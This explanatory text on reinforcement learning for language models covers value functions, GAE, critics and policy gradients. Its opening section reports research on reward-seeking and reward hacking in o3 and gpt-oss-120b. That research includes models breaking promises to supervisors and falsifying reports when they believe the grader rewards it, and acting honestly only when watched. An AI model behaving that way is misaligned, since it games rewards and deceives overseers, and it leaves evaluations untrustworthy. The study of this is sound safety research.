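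Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may hack by skipping difficult software tests out of fixed habit, without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

The model's stated reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the beliefs and watched what happened. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on invented articles and papers with opposite content. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. Their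 measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share when the developer prefers them

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +40 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The comparison matters because a single set of documents might make comprehensions more familiar or lead the model to infer that users want them too.

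Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders, but not to authorities in general.

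The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

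Models with known tendencies provided a check on the method. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap moved much less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. Since the unmodified gpt-oss-120b also had a positive gap, such gaps seem fairly ordinary, so the change during training is more informative than the level at any one time.

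These results count against the strong claim that trained models don't pursue reward, but they fit Turner's account of how training works. o3 could already represent graders, and training apparently strengthened the computations that took them into account because they led to enough reward. The measurements don't show whether the model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also come from a single run, and o3 had no safety training at that point.

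One explanation for the trend is that a general strategy gets more practice than a specialised one. Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful updates spread over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be strengthened about 10 times, while asking "what does the grader want?" might help on all 1,000. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its mathematical toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is initially rare.

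A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments, yet it isn't reward-seeking. The argument explains why general strategies spread, but which one spreads furthest also depends on the starting model's tendencies and how well each strategy works. Reward-seeking has a particular advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that predicts those mistakes can get more reward than one that just does the task well.

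Reward-seeking would make tests of a model's honesty harder to interpret. A model that keeps its promises only because it thinks it is being graded on honesty will pass such a test, but may break its promises when it believes nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising the bad behaviour may not fix this, since the penalty may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

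## Value functions and advantages

Even with a perfect reward, the training algorithm must still work out which tokens in a long response deserve credit or blame for its single score. This problem is called *credit assignment*. The classic tool for it is the value function, which estimates partway through a response what score the finished response will get. If the estimate drops sharply after one token, that token probably lowered the score.

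### Values of states and actions

The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy π makes every choice from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and π makes every later choice. With G_t for the return from step t and E for an average over everything random that follows, the definitions are

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

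Q(s, a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a]

The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For the printer prompt, the starting policy gives these figures:

| State | V | Next token | Probability | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | "Try" | 0.8 | 1.375 | +0.275 |
| Start | 1.1 | "Give" | 0.2 | 0 | −1.1 |
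| After "Try" | 1.375 | "again" | 0.625 | 1 | −0.375 |
| After "Try" | 1.375 | "restarting" | 0.375 | 2 | +0.625 |
| After "Give" | 0 | "up" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities, because V is the average of the Q values under the same weights. The token "up" has an advantage of zero, so "Give" accounts for all of the gap between response C's reward and the higher reward expected at the start.

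For response A, "Try again", a method that treats the whole response as one action gives it an advantage of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and applies that to both tokens, so it discourages "Try" along with "again". The token-level advantages are +0.275 for "Try" and −0.375 for "again", which add up to the same −0.1. With no discounting, the token-level advantages always add up to the response's score minus the value at the start, so a value function changes how the credit is divided among the tokens but not the total.

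### The Bellman equation

A return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. Averaging both sides over what can happen after action a gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Averaging again, over the actions that the policy might choose, gives the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

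The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. At the start of the printer example, it gives a value of 0.8 × 1.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1.

The equation becomes simpler for text, as Lambert notes, because only one next state is possible: the old text plus the chosen token. The inner sum disappears. With γ = 1, what remains is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

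A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Ignoring the penalty for drift, the reward is zero before the last token, so the advantage of each earlier token is the change in value it brings. These advantages can be computed with a network for V, which outputs one number per position, by subtracting each value from the next. A network for Q would need an output for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens at every position.

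The simplification fails when something other than the policy adds to the text. Suppose an agent sends a search query. With probability 0.7 it gets back a useful page, which leaves it in a state worth 0.9. Otherwise it gets a useless page, which leaves it in a state worth 0.2. The query is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the query was the agent's only option, its true advantage is zero, but in a run where the useful page comes back, the change in value is +0.21. The change in value still estimates the advantage correctly on average, but in any one run it also depends on which page happens to come back.

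### Predicting the return and scoring the result

Value functions and reward models are easy to confuse because both take text and produce one number, and developers usually build both from a language model with its last layer replaced. The reward model scores a finished response, regardless of which policy wrote it. The value function predicts the return from an unfinished response, so its prediction depends on the policy that will finish it.

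The half-written response "Try" has a value of 1.375, the average score of its two possible endings under the current policy. A reward model would not necessarily output that number, because it was trained on complete responses and may score "Try" as a uselessly short answer. The value also rises as the policy learns to write "restarting" more often, while the reward model's output stays the same. The two agree only when the response is complete.

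### Waiting for the end or learning from the next estimate

An algorithm rarely knows the true values, so it has to estimate them from sampled responses. *Monte Carlo* estimation waits for the response to end and uses the return as the target. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning looks only one step ahead and uses the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state. After each step it adjusts the estimate with

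V(s) ← V(s) + α [R_{t+1} + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, written δ. Learning one estimate from another like this is *bootstrapping*.

At the start of the printer example, the Monte Carlo target is one of the possible scores, 0, 1 or 2. These targets average 1.1, with a variance of 0.49. If the later value estimates are exact, the TD target is 1.375 when the first token is "Try" and 0 when it is "Give". The average is also 1.1, but the variance is 0.30, because the target no longer depends on the second token. The difference can be much larger in a long response, where a Monte Carlo target for the first token depends on hundreds of later random choices.

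The drawback of TD targets is that errors in the value estimates bias them. If the estimate for "Try" is wrongly 0.9, the TD targets for the start average 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 instead of 1.1. This average stays wrong until the estimate for "Try" improves, however many first tokens are sampled. Monte Carlo targets don't have this bias because they don't use value estimates.

One-step TD learning also passes information back slowly. Suppose the algorithm keeps a separate value estimate for every state, and all of them start at zero. The first pass over a finished response corrects only the last estimate, the second pass also corrects the one before it, and so on, so the score takes 500 passes to reach the start of a 500-token response. Monte Carlo corrects all 500 estimates in one pass, but TD learning can start before an episode ends, which matters for tasks that never end, such as controlling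 a thermostat.

### Generalised advantage estimation

An algorithm can also look n steps ahead before it relies on an estimate. With δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the advantage estimates for one, two and three steps are

Â⁽¹⁾ = δ_t

Â⁽²⁾ = δ_t + γδ_{t+1}

Â⁽³⁾ = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + γ²δ_{t+2}

The sums work because each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Looking further ahead raises the variance and lowers the bias. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids choosing a single n by averaging all of these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

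Â_t = (1 − λ) [Â⁽¹⁾ + λÂ⁽²⁾ + λ²Â⁽³⁾ + …]

The error δ_t appears in every term, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. The error δ_{t+1} appears from the second term onwards, so its weight is γ(1 − λ)(λ + λ² + …) = γλ. Continuing in this way gives

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

In practice, a program starts at the end of the response and works backwards with Â_t = δ_t + γλÂ_{t+1}.

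Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end. The estimated values before each token are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and γ is 1.

| Token | Value before it | TD error (also the advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.471 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.2 |
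| 3 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the estimated value, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. The choice of λ also determines whether training encourages or discourages the second token. Its advantage is −0.2 when calculated from the value estimates alone, because the estimated value fell after that token, but it is positive when calculated mostly from the final reward, because the response did better than predicted. If the value estimates are accurate, −0.2 is the better measure of the token's effect.

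Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, the final reward's direct weight in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. This resembles discounting, but it does no harm when the value estimates are exact, because they already include the expected reward. When the estimates are poor, the training signal for the early tokens of a long response comes mostly from errors in the estimates.

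### The critic in RLHF

In PPO, the values come from a critic, which trains alongside the policy. The critic is usually a language model of similar size that outputs one number at each token. Developers start it from the fine-tuned model or the reward model, so that it already has some grasp of language. Training then reduces the squared error

loss = ½ (V̂(s_t) − G_t)²

averaged over tokens, where V̂ is the critic's prediction and G_t the return that followed. With GAE, many programs replace G_t with the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. The critic's output serves as a fixed number in the policy's update, so that improving the policy doesn't distort the critic.

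The return in this loss usually includes a per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a critic in RLHF usually predicts the score minus the penalties still to come. Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.1, and training has moved the probability of "Try" from 0.8 to 0.75 and that of "restarting" after "Try" from 0.375 to 0.667. The penalty term is −0.1 × ln(0.75/0.8) = +0.006 for "Try" and −0.1 × ln(0.667/0.375) = −0.058 for "restarting". Response B still scores 2 at the end, so the critic's target is 1.949 at the start and 1.942 after "Try".

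The critic also has to keep up with a changing policy, so the basic PPO setup in *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance study of reasoning models, gives the critic twice the policy's learning rate.

The critic's main drawback is the memory it needs. RLHF already uses the policy, the reference model and usually a reward model, and the critic adds a fourth network. Unlike the reference and reward models, the critic is trained alongside the policy, so the computer must also store the optimiser's running records for each of its parameters. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 16 bytes per parameter. According to Verma, dropping the critic saves close to half of a run's memory.

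### Can critics tell good steps from bad ones?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether critics assign credit in enough detail to justify using them. They used PPO to train models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. To estimate the true value of a half-written solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted the correct answers.

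For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and very low values to good ones. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one at close to the chance rate of one in five for most of training. The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

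These critics seemed to perform well by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. But this measure mostly reflects how well a critic separates easy problems from hard ones, so a critic can score well and still be useless for comparing steps. Suppose half the problems are easy, with true values of 0.95 after a good step and 0.85 after a bad one, and half are hard, with true values of 0.15 and 0.05. A critic that outputs 0.9 throughout every easy problem and 0.1 throughout every hard one has an explained variance of 64%. A perfect critic would reach only 65%, because the remaining variation in returns is due to chance.

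Later work suggests that this is what critics tend to learn. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the pattern *value flattening*: the critic captures the differences between responses but misses the changes in value within one response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how well a critic can learn to distinguish between responses. Its critic for mathematics started with an explained variance of −32, meaning that the variance of its errors was 33 times that of the returns, and reached about 0.55. Given a correct and an incorrect response, the trained critic ranked the correct one higher about 95% of the time. The method then freezes this critic and uses it in place of the reward, so the policy can over-optimise by exploiting any errors the critic makes.

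Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates. A language model can restart from any half-written text, unlike a robot, which can't return to the middle of a fall. VinePPO feeds the partial solution back to the policy, samples nine endings and averages their rewards. If six of nine endings are correct before a reasoning step and three of nine after it, the step gets an advantage of −0.33. VinePPO uses the extra endings only to estimate values, not to update the policy directly.

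Each VinePPO training step took up to twice as long as a PPO step for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one. It also ended with higher accuracy than GRPO and RLOO, which give every token in a response the same advantage. Since the PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, this is good evidence that accurate credit assignment helps and that PPO's critics weren't providing it. The models were small by 2026 standards, and every task was a math problem whose answer a program can check.

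### Repairing the critic

On problems that need long reasoning, a poor critic can ruin training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on the AIME competition ended at 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The researchers traced the collapse to two faults in the critic.

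One fault came from initializing the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model tends to give low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's predictions rose as each response neared completion, regardless of its content, and every token appeared to improve the response. If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives an undeserved advantage of about 0.2 to a token 100 places from the end, but only about 0.08 to a token 10 places from the end. Training therefore favoured early tokens over late ones, and the responses became shorter.

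The other fault was the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens of a long response, so the critic learned their values mainly from its own predictions for later tokens.

The remedies are simple. Before training the policy, Yuan and colleagues froze it and trained the critic on the returns of its responses. About 100 steps of this worked better than 50 or 150. They also used separate values of λ. The critic always learned from full returns (λ = 1), while the policy's advantages could use a lower λ. These are the AIME results for different settings of the policy's λ, with the repaired critic:

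| Method | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |
| PPO with repaired critic | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO with repaired critic | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with repaired critic | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with repaired critic | 1 | 29.4% |

At λ = 1, the critic only provides a baseline to subtract from the final reward, and PPO did worse than GRPO. PPO did better only when the advantages also used the critic's estimates of later positions, so the benefit came from a limited amount of bootstrapping. In a longer comparison that allowed responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% on AIME to GRPO's 38.9%, but the two were level on science questions and programming contests. Most of the training problems were mathematical.

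*VAPO*, from the same company and several of the same researchers, added a λ that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

GAE's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, so this formula sets it to 5% of the response length. A 1,000-token response gets a λ of 0.98 and a horizon of 50 tokens, while a 10,000-token response gets 0.998 and 500 tokens. Advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic, which works only if the critic has learned from full returns.

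*VAPO* scored 60% on AIME 2024. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that has no critic, scored 50%, and ordinary PPO scored 5%. When the critic was not trained in advance, *VAPO*'s score fell to 11%, so a badly prepared critic was far worse than no critic. The score fell to 33% without separate values of λ, and to 45% with the same λ for responses of every length.

The evidence that using a good critic is better than using none is weaker. Four of *VAPO*'s seven changes to PPO don't involve the value function. One of these four, extra training to imitate correct responses, accounts for about 6 points, and DAPO doesn't use it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so *VAPO*'s 10-point lead over DAPO amounts to three problems, although three runs all peaked at 60 or 61%.

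### Why most developers drop the critic

In games and robotics, methods with a critic or another learned value function dominate, because estimates from complete episodes are too noisy. In their 2026 survey, however, Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic have become the default for language models. One reason they give is that sampling several responses to the same prompt takes little compute, so the group's average reward can stand in for the critic's estimate at the start of the response. The other is that removing the critic saves a great deal of memory. ReMax, an early method without a critic, matched PPO's results with half the memory and twice the training speed.

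Nearly all of these methods assign credit by Monte Carlo, passing the final score to every token. Yang and colleagues describe bootstrapping for language models as largely unexplored. One reason is that a single score at the end provides no intermediate rewards to learn from. They also found no method that trains the policy by backpropagating through a critic, a standard approach in robotics. This would take a great deal of computation with a critic of this size, and existing versions for discrete choices assume far fewer options than the 32,000 to 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary.

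Some methods assign finer-grained credit without a critic. TEMPO, one of those in the survey, arranges the responses to a prompt in a tree and averages the scores below each branch. If ten responses to the printer prompt include five of A, three of B and two of C, then eight begin with "Try", and their average score is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2)/8 = 1.375. This average equals the exact value of "Try" and requires no extra sampling. The approach is less useful later in long responses, since few samples share more than their opening words.

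Researchers have also tried using values to choose tokens directly. In *Q-learning*, the target for an action's value is the reward plus the value of the best next action, rather than the average value of the policy's next actions. Some methods train a separate value network in a similar way and add its estimates to a language model's raw scores, which steers the output without changing the model's weights. Yang and colleagues see possible gains in sample efficiency and stability, but only a few studies have pursued this approach.

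### Where a critic should help most

A critic and a large batch of responses are partly substitutes, because both reduce noise in the estimate of how to change the policy. Averaging over four times as many responses halves the noise, so a developer who can generate enough of them may not need a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, and finds that neither is always better. PPO does better when the computing budget is small, even after counting the computation used to train the critic. With a large budget, GRPO matches PPO and uses less computation.

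The batch size at which GRPO catches up grows with the length and complexity of the task. An agent may take dozens of turns and write tens of thousands of tokens but receive only a single pass or fail at the end. Spreading that one result over more actions makes the estimate noisier. Longer responses also take more compute to generate, so it makes sense to learn more from each attempt. In the study's experiments with agents that use a computer terminal, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's estimated processor time, excluding any charges for tools or judges. The study used only one starting model in each of its two language-model settings, which differed in several ways, so its results can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

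Restarting from the middle, as VinePPO does, is also harder for these agents because the program would have to restore files, web pages and anything else the agent had changed. A critic needs only the text, and it may not need to evaluate every token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that critics' values change mainly between an agent's turns and stay fairly stable within them. This could be value flattening, or the values could be correct, since the result of a command often reveals more about the likely outcome than any word in the command. The method therefore estimates one advantage for each turn and makes only small adjustments for individual tokens.

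Ordinary RLHF has few of the conditions that make a critic worthwhile. Each episode is a single response, drawing more samples takes only computing time, and the reward model gives graded scores instead of rewarding only rare successes. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues in which RLOO, a method without a critic, consistently outperformed PPO at training language models on human preferences.

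## Policy gradients: from a score to a change in the model

Suppose the language model has written "Try restarting" and the reward model has scored it 2. The training algorithm has to use that one number to adjust billions of parameters. In supervised learning, backpropagation works backwards through the network from the loss, calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Although the reward model is also a neural network, backpropagation can't run from the reward through the response into the language model, because the response is made of discrete tokens and the sampling step that chose them has no usable derivative.

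Backpropagation stops at the response because the program picks each token at random from a fixed list. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed which random choices backpropagation can pass through. If a network outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a normal distribution, and the program draws a number y from it, we can write y as μ + σz, where z is noise that doesn't depend on the network. With σ and z fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises y by 0.01, so backpropagation can continue. A choice between "again" and "restarting" has no such formula, because there are no values between the two tokens.

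The average reward, however, changes smoothly with the probabilities. In the running example it is π(A) × 1 + π(B) × 2 + π(C) × 0. With three responses, we could differentiate this sum directly. A real model has far too many possible responses to add up, so the algorithm has to estimate the derivative from the few it samples.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and τ for a whole episode, with its states and actions. The policy produces τ with probability p_θ(τ), and the episode's total reward is R(τ). Training should raise the expected reward

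J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. Changing θ changes how likely an episode is but not what it earns, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇p_θ(τ)

Sampling can't estimate this sum yet, because the terms ∇p_θ(τ) are not probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. The *log-derivative trick* solves the problem. By the chain rule, ∇ln p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇ln p. Substituting this gives

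∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇ln p_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇ln p_θ(τ)]

This is an average over episodes that the policy itself produces, so a program can estimate it by averaging over a sample of them. Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* that p_θ(τ) doesn't have to appear in the code, since likely episodes already turn up more often in the sample.

The next step is to expand the probability of an episode. It is the probability of the starting state, d₀(s₀), multiplied at each step by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the state that follows. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

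ln p_θ(τ) = ln d₀(s₀) + Σ_t ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The parameters affect only the middle term. The choice of prompt and the transitions don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇ln π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

The result matters more for an agent that searches the web than for a single response, where the transitions were certain anyway. The algorithm can improve the agent's queries without knowing how likely the search engine was to return any particular page.

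An action can't affect rewards that the agent has already received, so the algorithm can replace R(τ) with G_t, the return from step t onwards. This removes some noise without changing the average gradient. With a single reward at the end and no discount, G_t equals R(τ) at every token, so the replacement makes no difference.

### One step on the running example

We can apply the formula to responses A, B and C by treating the model as three adjustable raw scores, one per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If the model samples response y, the derivative of ln π(y) is 1 − π(y) with respect to y's raw score and −π(k) with respect to the raw score of any other response k. For example, if the model samples B, the derivatives are −0.5 for A, +0.7 for B and −0.2 for C. The formula multiplies these derivatives by B's reward of 2.

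| Sampled response | Probability | Reward | A's raw score | B's raw score | C's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | −1.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | −0.05 | +0.27 | −0.22 |

The last row is the policy gradient. A step of size 1 adds these numbers to the raw scores. This changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.462, 0.382 and 0.156, and raises the expected reward from 1.1 to 1.226.

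A became less likely even though it earned a positive reward. The averages in the table simplify to

∂J/∂z_k = π(k) [r(k) − J]

where z_k is the raw score of response k. A response gains if its reward beats the current average, and A's reward of 1 falls just short of 1.1.

Reinforcement learning has trouble with rare responses because of the factor π(k). If B had a probability of one in a thousand, the derivative with respect to its raw score would be less than 0.002, no matter how many responses the algorithm sampled. The film-quotation experiments had the same problem.

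A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt instead of storing a separate raw score for each response, so a step that makes B more likely for this prompt may also change the network's advice about scanners.

### The policy gradient theorem

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the result in terms of action values:

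∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a | s)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s in an episode, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. The theorem shows that the gradient can be computed without ∇d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. This is useful because ∇d(s) would be very hard to estimate.

The proof starts from V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a). Differentiating each product gives two parts, Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s), which appears in the theorem, and π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a). By the Bellman equation, ∇Q(s, a) is the average of γ∇V over the next states, because the parameters don't affect the immediate reward or the transitions. Each ∇V splits into the same two parts, one step later. Repeating this collects Q ∇π at every state the agent might reach, weighted by how likely the agent is to get there.

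In the token-level version of the printer example, with a softmax over the next token, the derivative with respect to each token's raw score is d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a).

| State | Chance of reaching it | Token | Probability | Advantage | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | "Try" | 0.8 | +0.275 | +0.22 |
| Start | 1 | "Give" | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.22 |
| After "Try" | 0.8 | "again" | 0.625 | −0.375 | −0.1875 |
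| After "Try" | 0.8 | "restarting" | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.1875 |
| After "Give" | 0.2 | "up" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making "Try" more likely also gives the model more chances to write "restarting". The derivative of 0.22 already accounts for this, because the value of "Try" reflects what the model tends to write after it.

### REINFORCE

The simplest algorithm built on this gradient is REINFORCE, which Williams named and analysed. After each response it changes the parameters by

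Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ln π_θ(y | x)

where α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, which may be zero. The name is an acronym of "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", in which the factor is α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that if every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward. The 1992 paper also covers episodes of several steps with one reward at the end, where the rule adds up the gradients from all the steps. That is the situation in RLHF.

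The guarantee holds only on average, so a single update can easily make the policy worse. Suppose the first sample is A, with a reward of 1, and b is zero. A step of size 1 raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.681 and lowers B's to 0.184, so the expected reward falls from 1.1 to 1.05.

Such setbacks can become permanent. Williams discusses a simple case with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, where the algorithm is certain to settle on one action. The expected change always favours the better action, but the algorithm always has some chance of settling on the worse one. If an action is lucky early on, the algorithm chooses it more often, so it collects more reward, and the other action disappears from the samples. Entropy collapse in language models has the same cause.

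In 1999, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had attracted little attention. Related methods are now standard for language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the noise in REINFORCE's estimates is less of a problem for language models, because a pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for text had often started from random or weak models.

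### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Subtracting the same number b from every reward changes each individual update but leaves the average unchanged. The amount it removes from the average gradient is

E[b ∇ln π(y | x)] = b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ln π(y | x) = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The second equality is the log-derivative trick in reverse. The last steps hold because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt, or on the text so far if the actions are tokens, but it can't depend on the sampled action, or we couldn't take it outside the sum.

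Using a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. This table shows the estimated derivative for B's raw score from a single sampled response, first with no baseline and then with a baseline of 1.1, the expected reward.

| Sampled response | Probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 × (−0.3) = −0.30 | −0.1 × (−0.3) = +0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 × 0.7 = +1.40 | 0.9 × 0.7 = +0.63 |
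| C | 0.2 | 0 × (−0.3) = 0 | −1.1 × (−0.3) = +0.33 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Variance | | 0.560 | 0.068 |

Both columns average 0.27, but the variance is about one-eighth as large with the baseline. Without the baseline, the algorithm would need about eight times as many samples to estimate this derivative equally well. In the unlucky first update, where the model samples A, the baseline turns the reward of 1 into −0.1, so the step makes A slightly less likely and raises the expected reward to 1.106.

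A baseline doesn't reduce the variance for every parameter. The variance for C's raw score rises from 0.020 to 0.116, because sampling C had no effect without the baseline and now lowers C's probability. The total variance across all three raw scores still falls from 1.00 to 0.30. A baseline of 1.06 would minimise this total, so the expected reward is close to the best choice. This is why the value function makes a good baseline, and PPO's critic is in effect a learned baseline.

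Baselines matter even more in RLHF because human comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward. Without a baseline, adding 5 to every reward would raise the variance of the gradient estimate for B's raw score from 0.56 to 9.2. With the expected reward as the baseline, the variance would stay at 0.068.

### Baselines from several responses

The algorithm has to estimate the expected reward for a real prompt because the true value is unknown. One method that takes little computation, described by Ahmadian and colleagues, is to keep a running average of all rewards during training. But this gives every prompt the same estimate. If printer responses score around 7 and poems around −3, the running average might be 2, and the algorithm would treat every printer response as better than expected and every poem as worse.

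Sampling several responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average reward of the others. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = r_i − b_i, where b_i = (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

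A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Suppose the model writes A, B, B and C. The rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.829.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.333 | −0.333 | −0.25 | −0.302 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.905 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.905 |
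| C | 0 | 1.667 | −1.667 | −1.25 | −1.508 |

RLOO leaves out the response's own reward to meet the condition in the proof. A group mean that includes r_i depends on the response sampled, so it isn't a valid baseline, strictly speaking. In this case the damage is harmless. The total of all the rewards is r_i + (G − 1)b_i, so the group mean is that total divided by G, and

r_i − mean = r_i − [r_i + (G − 1)b_i] / G = [(G − 1)/G] (r_i − b_i)

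Subtracting the group mean therefore gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is 3/4 here. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

With the RLOO advantages, the gradient estimate from this group is −0.083, 0.5 and −0.417, while the true gradient is −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22. The signs are right, but the estimates are nearly twice as large as the true values, mainly because B came up twice in four samples when its probability is 0.3. In practice, averaging over many prompts reduces such errors.

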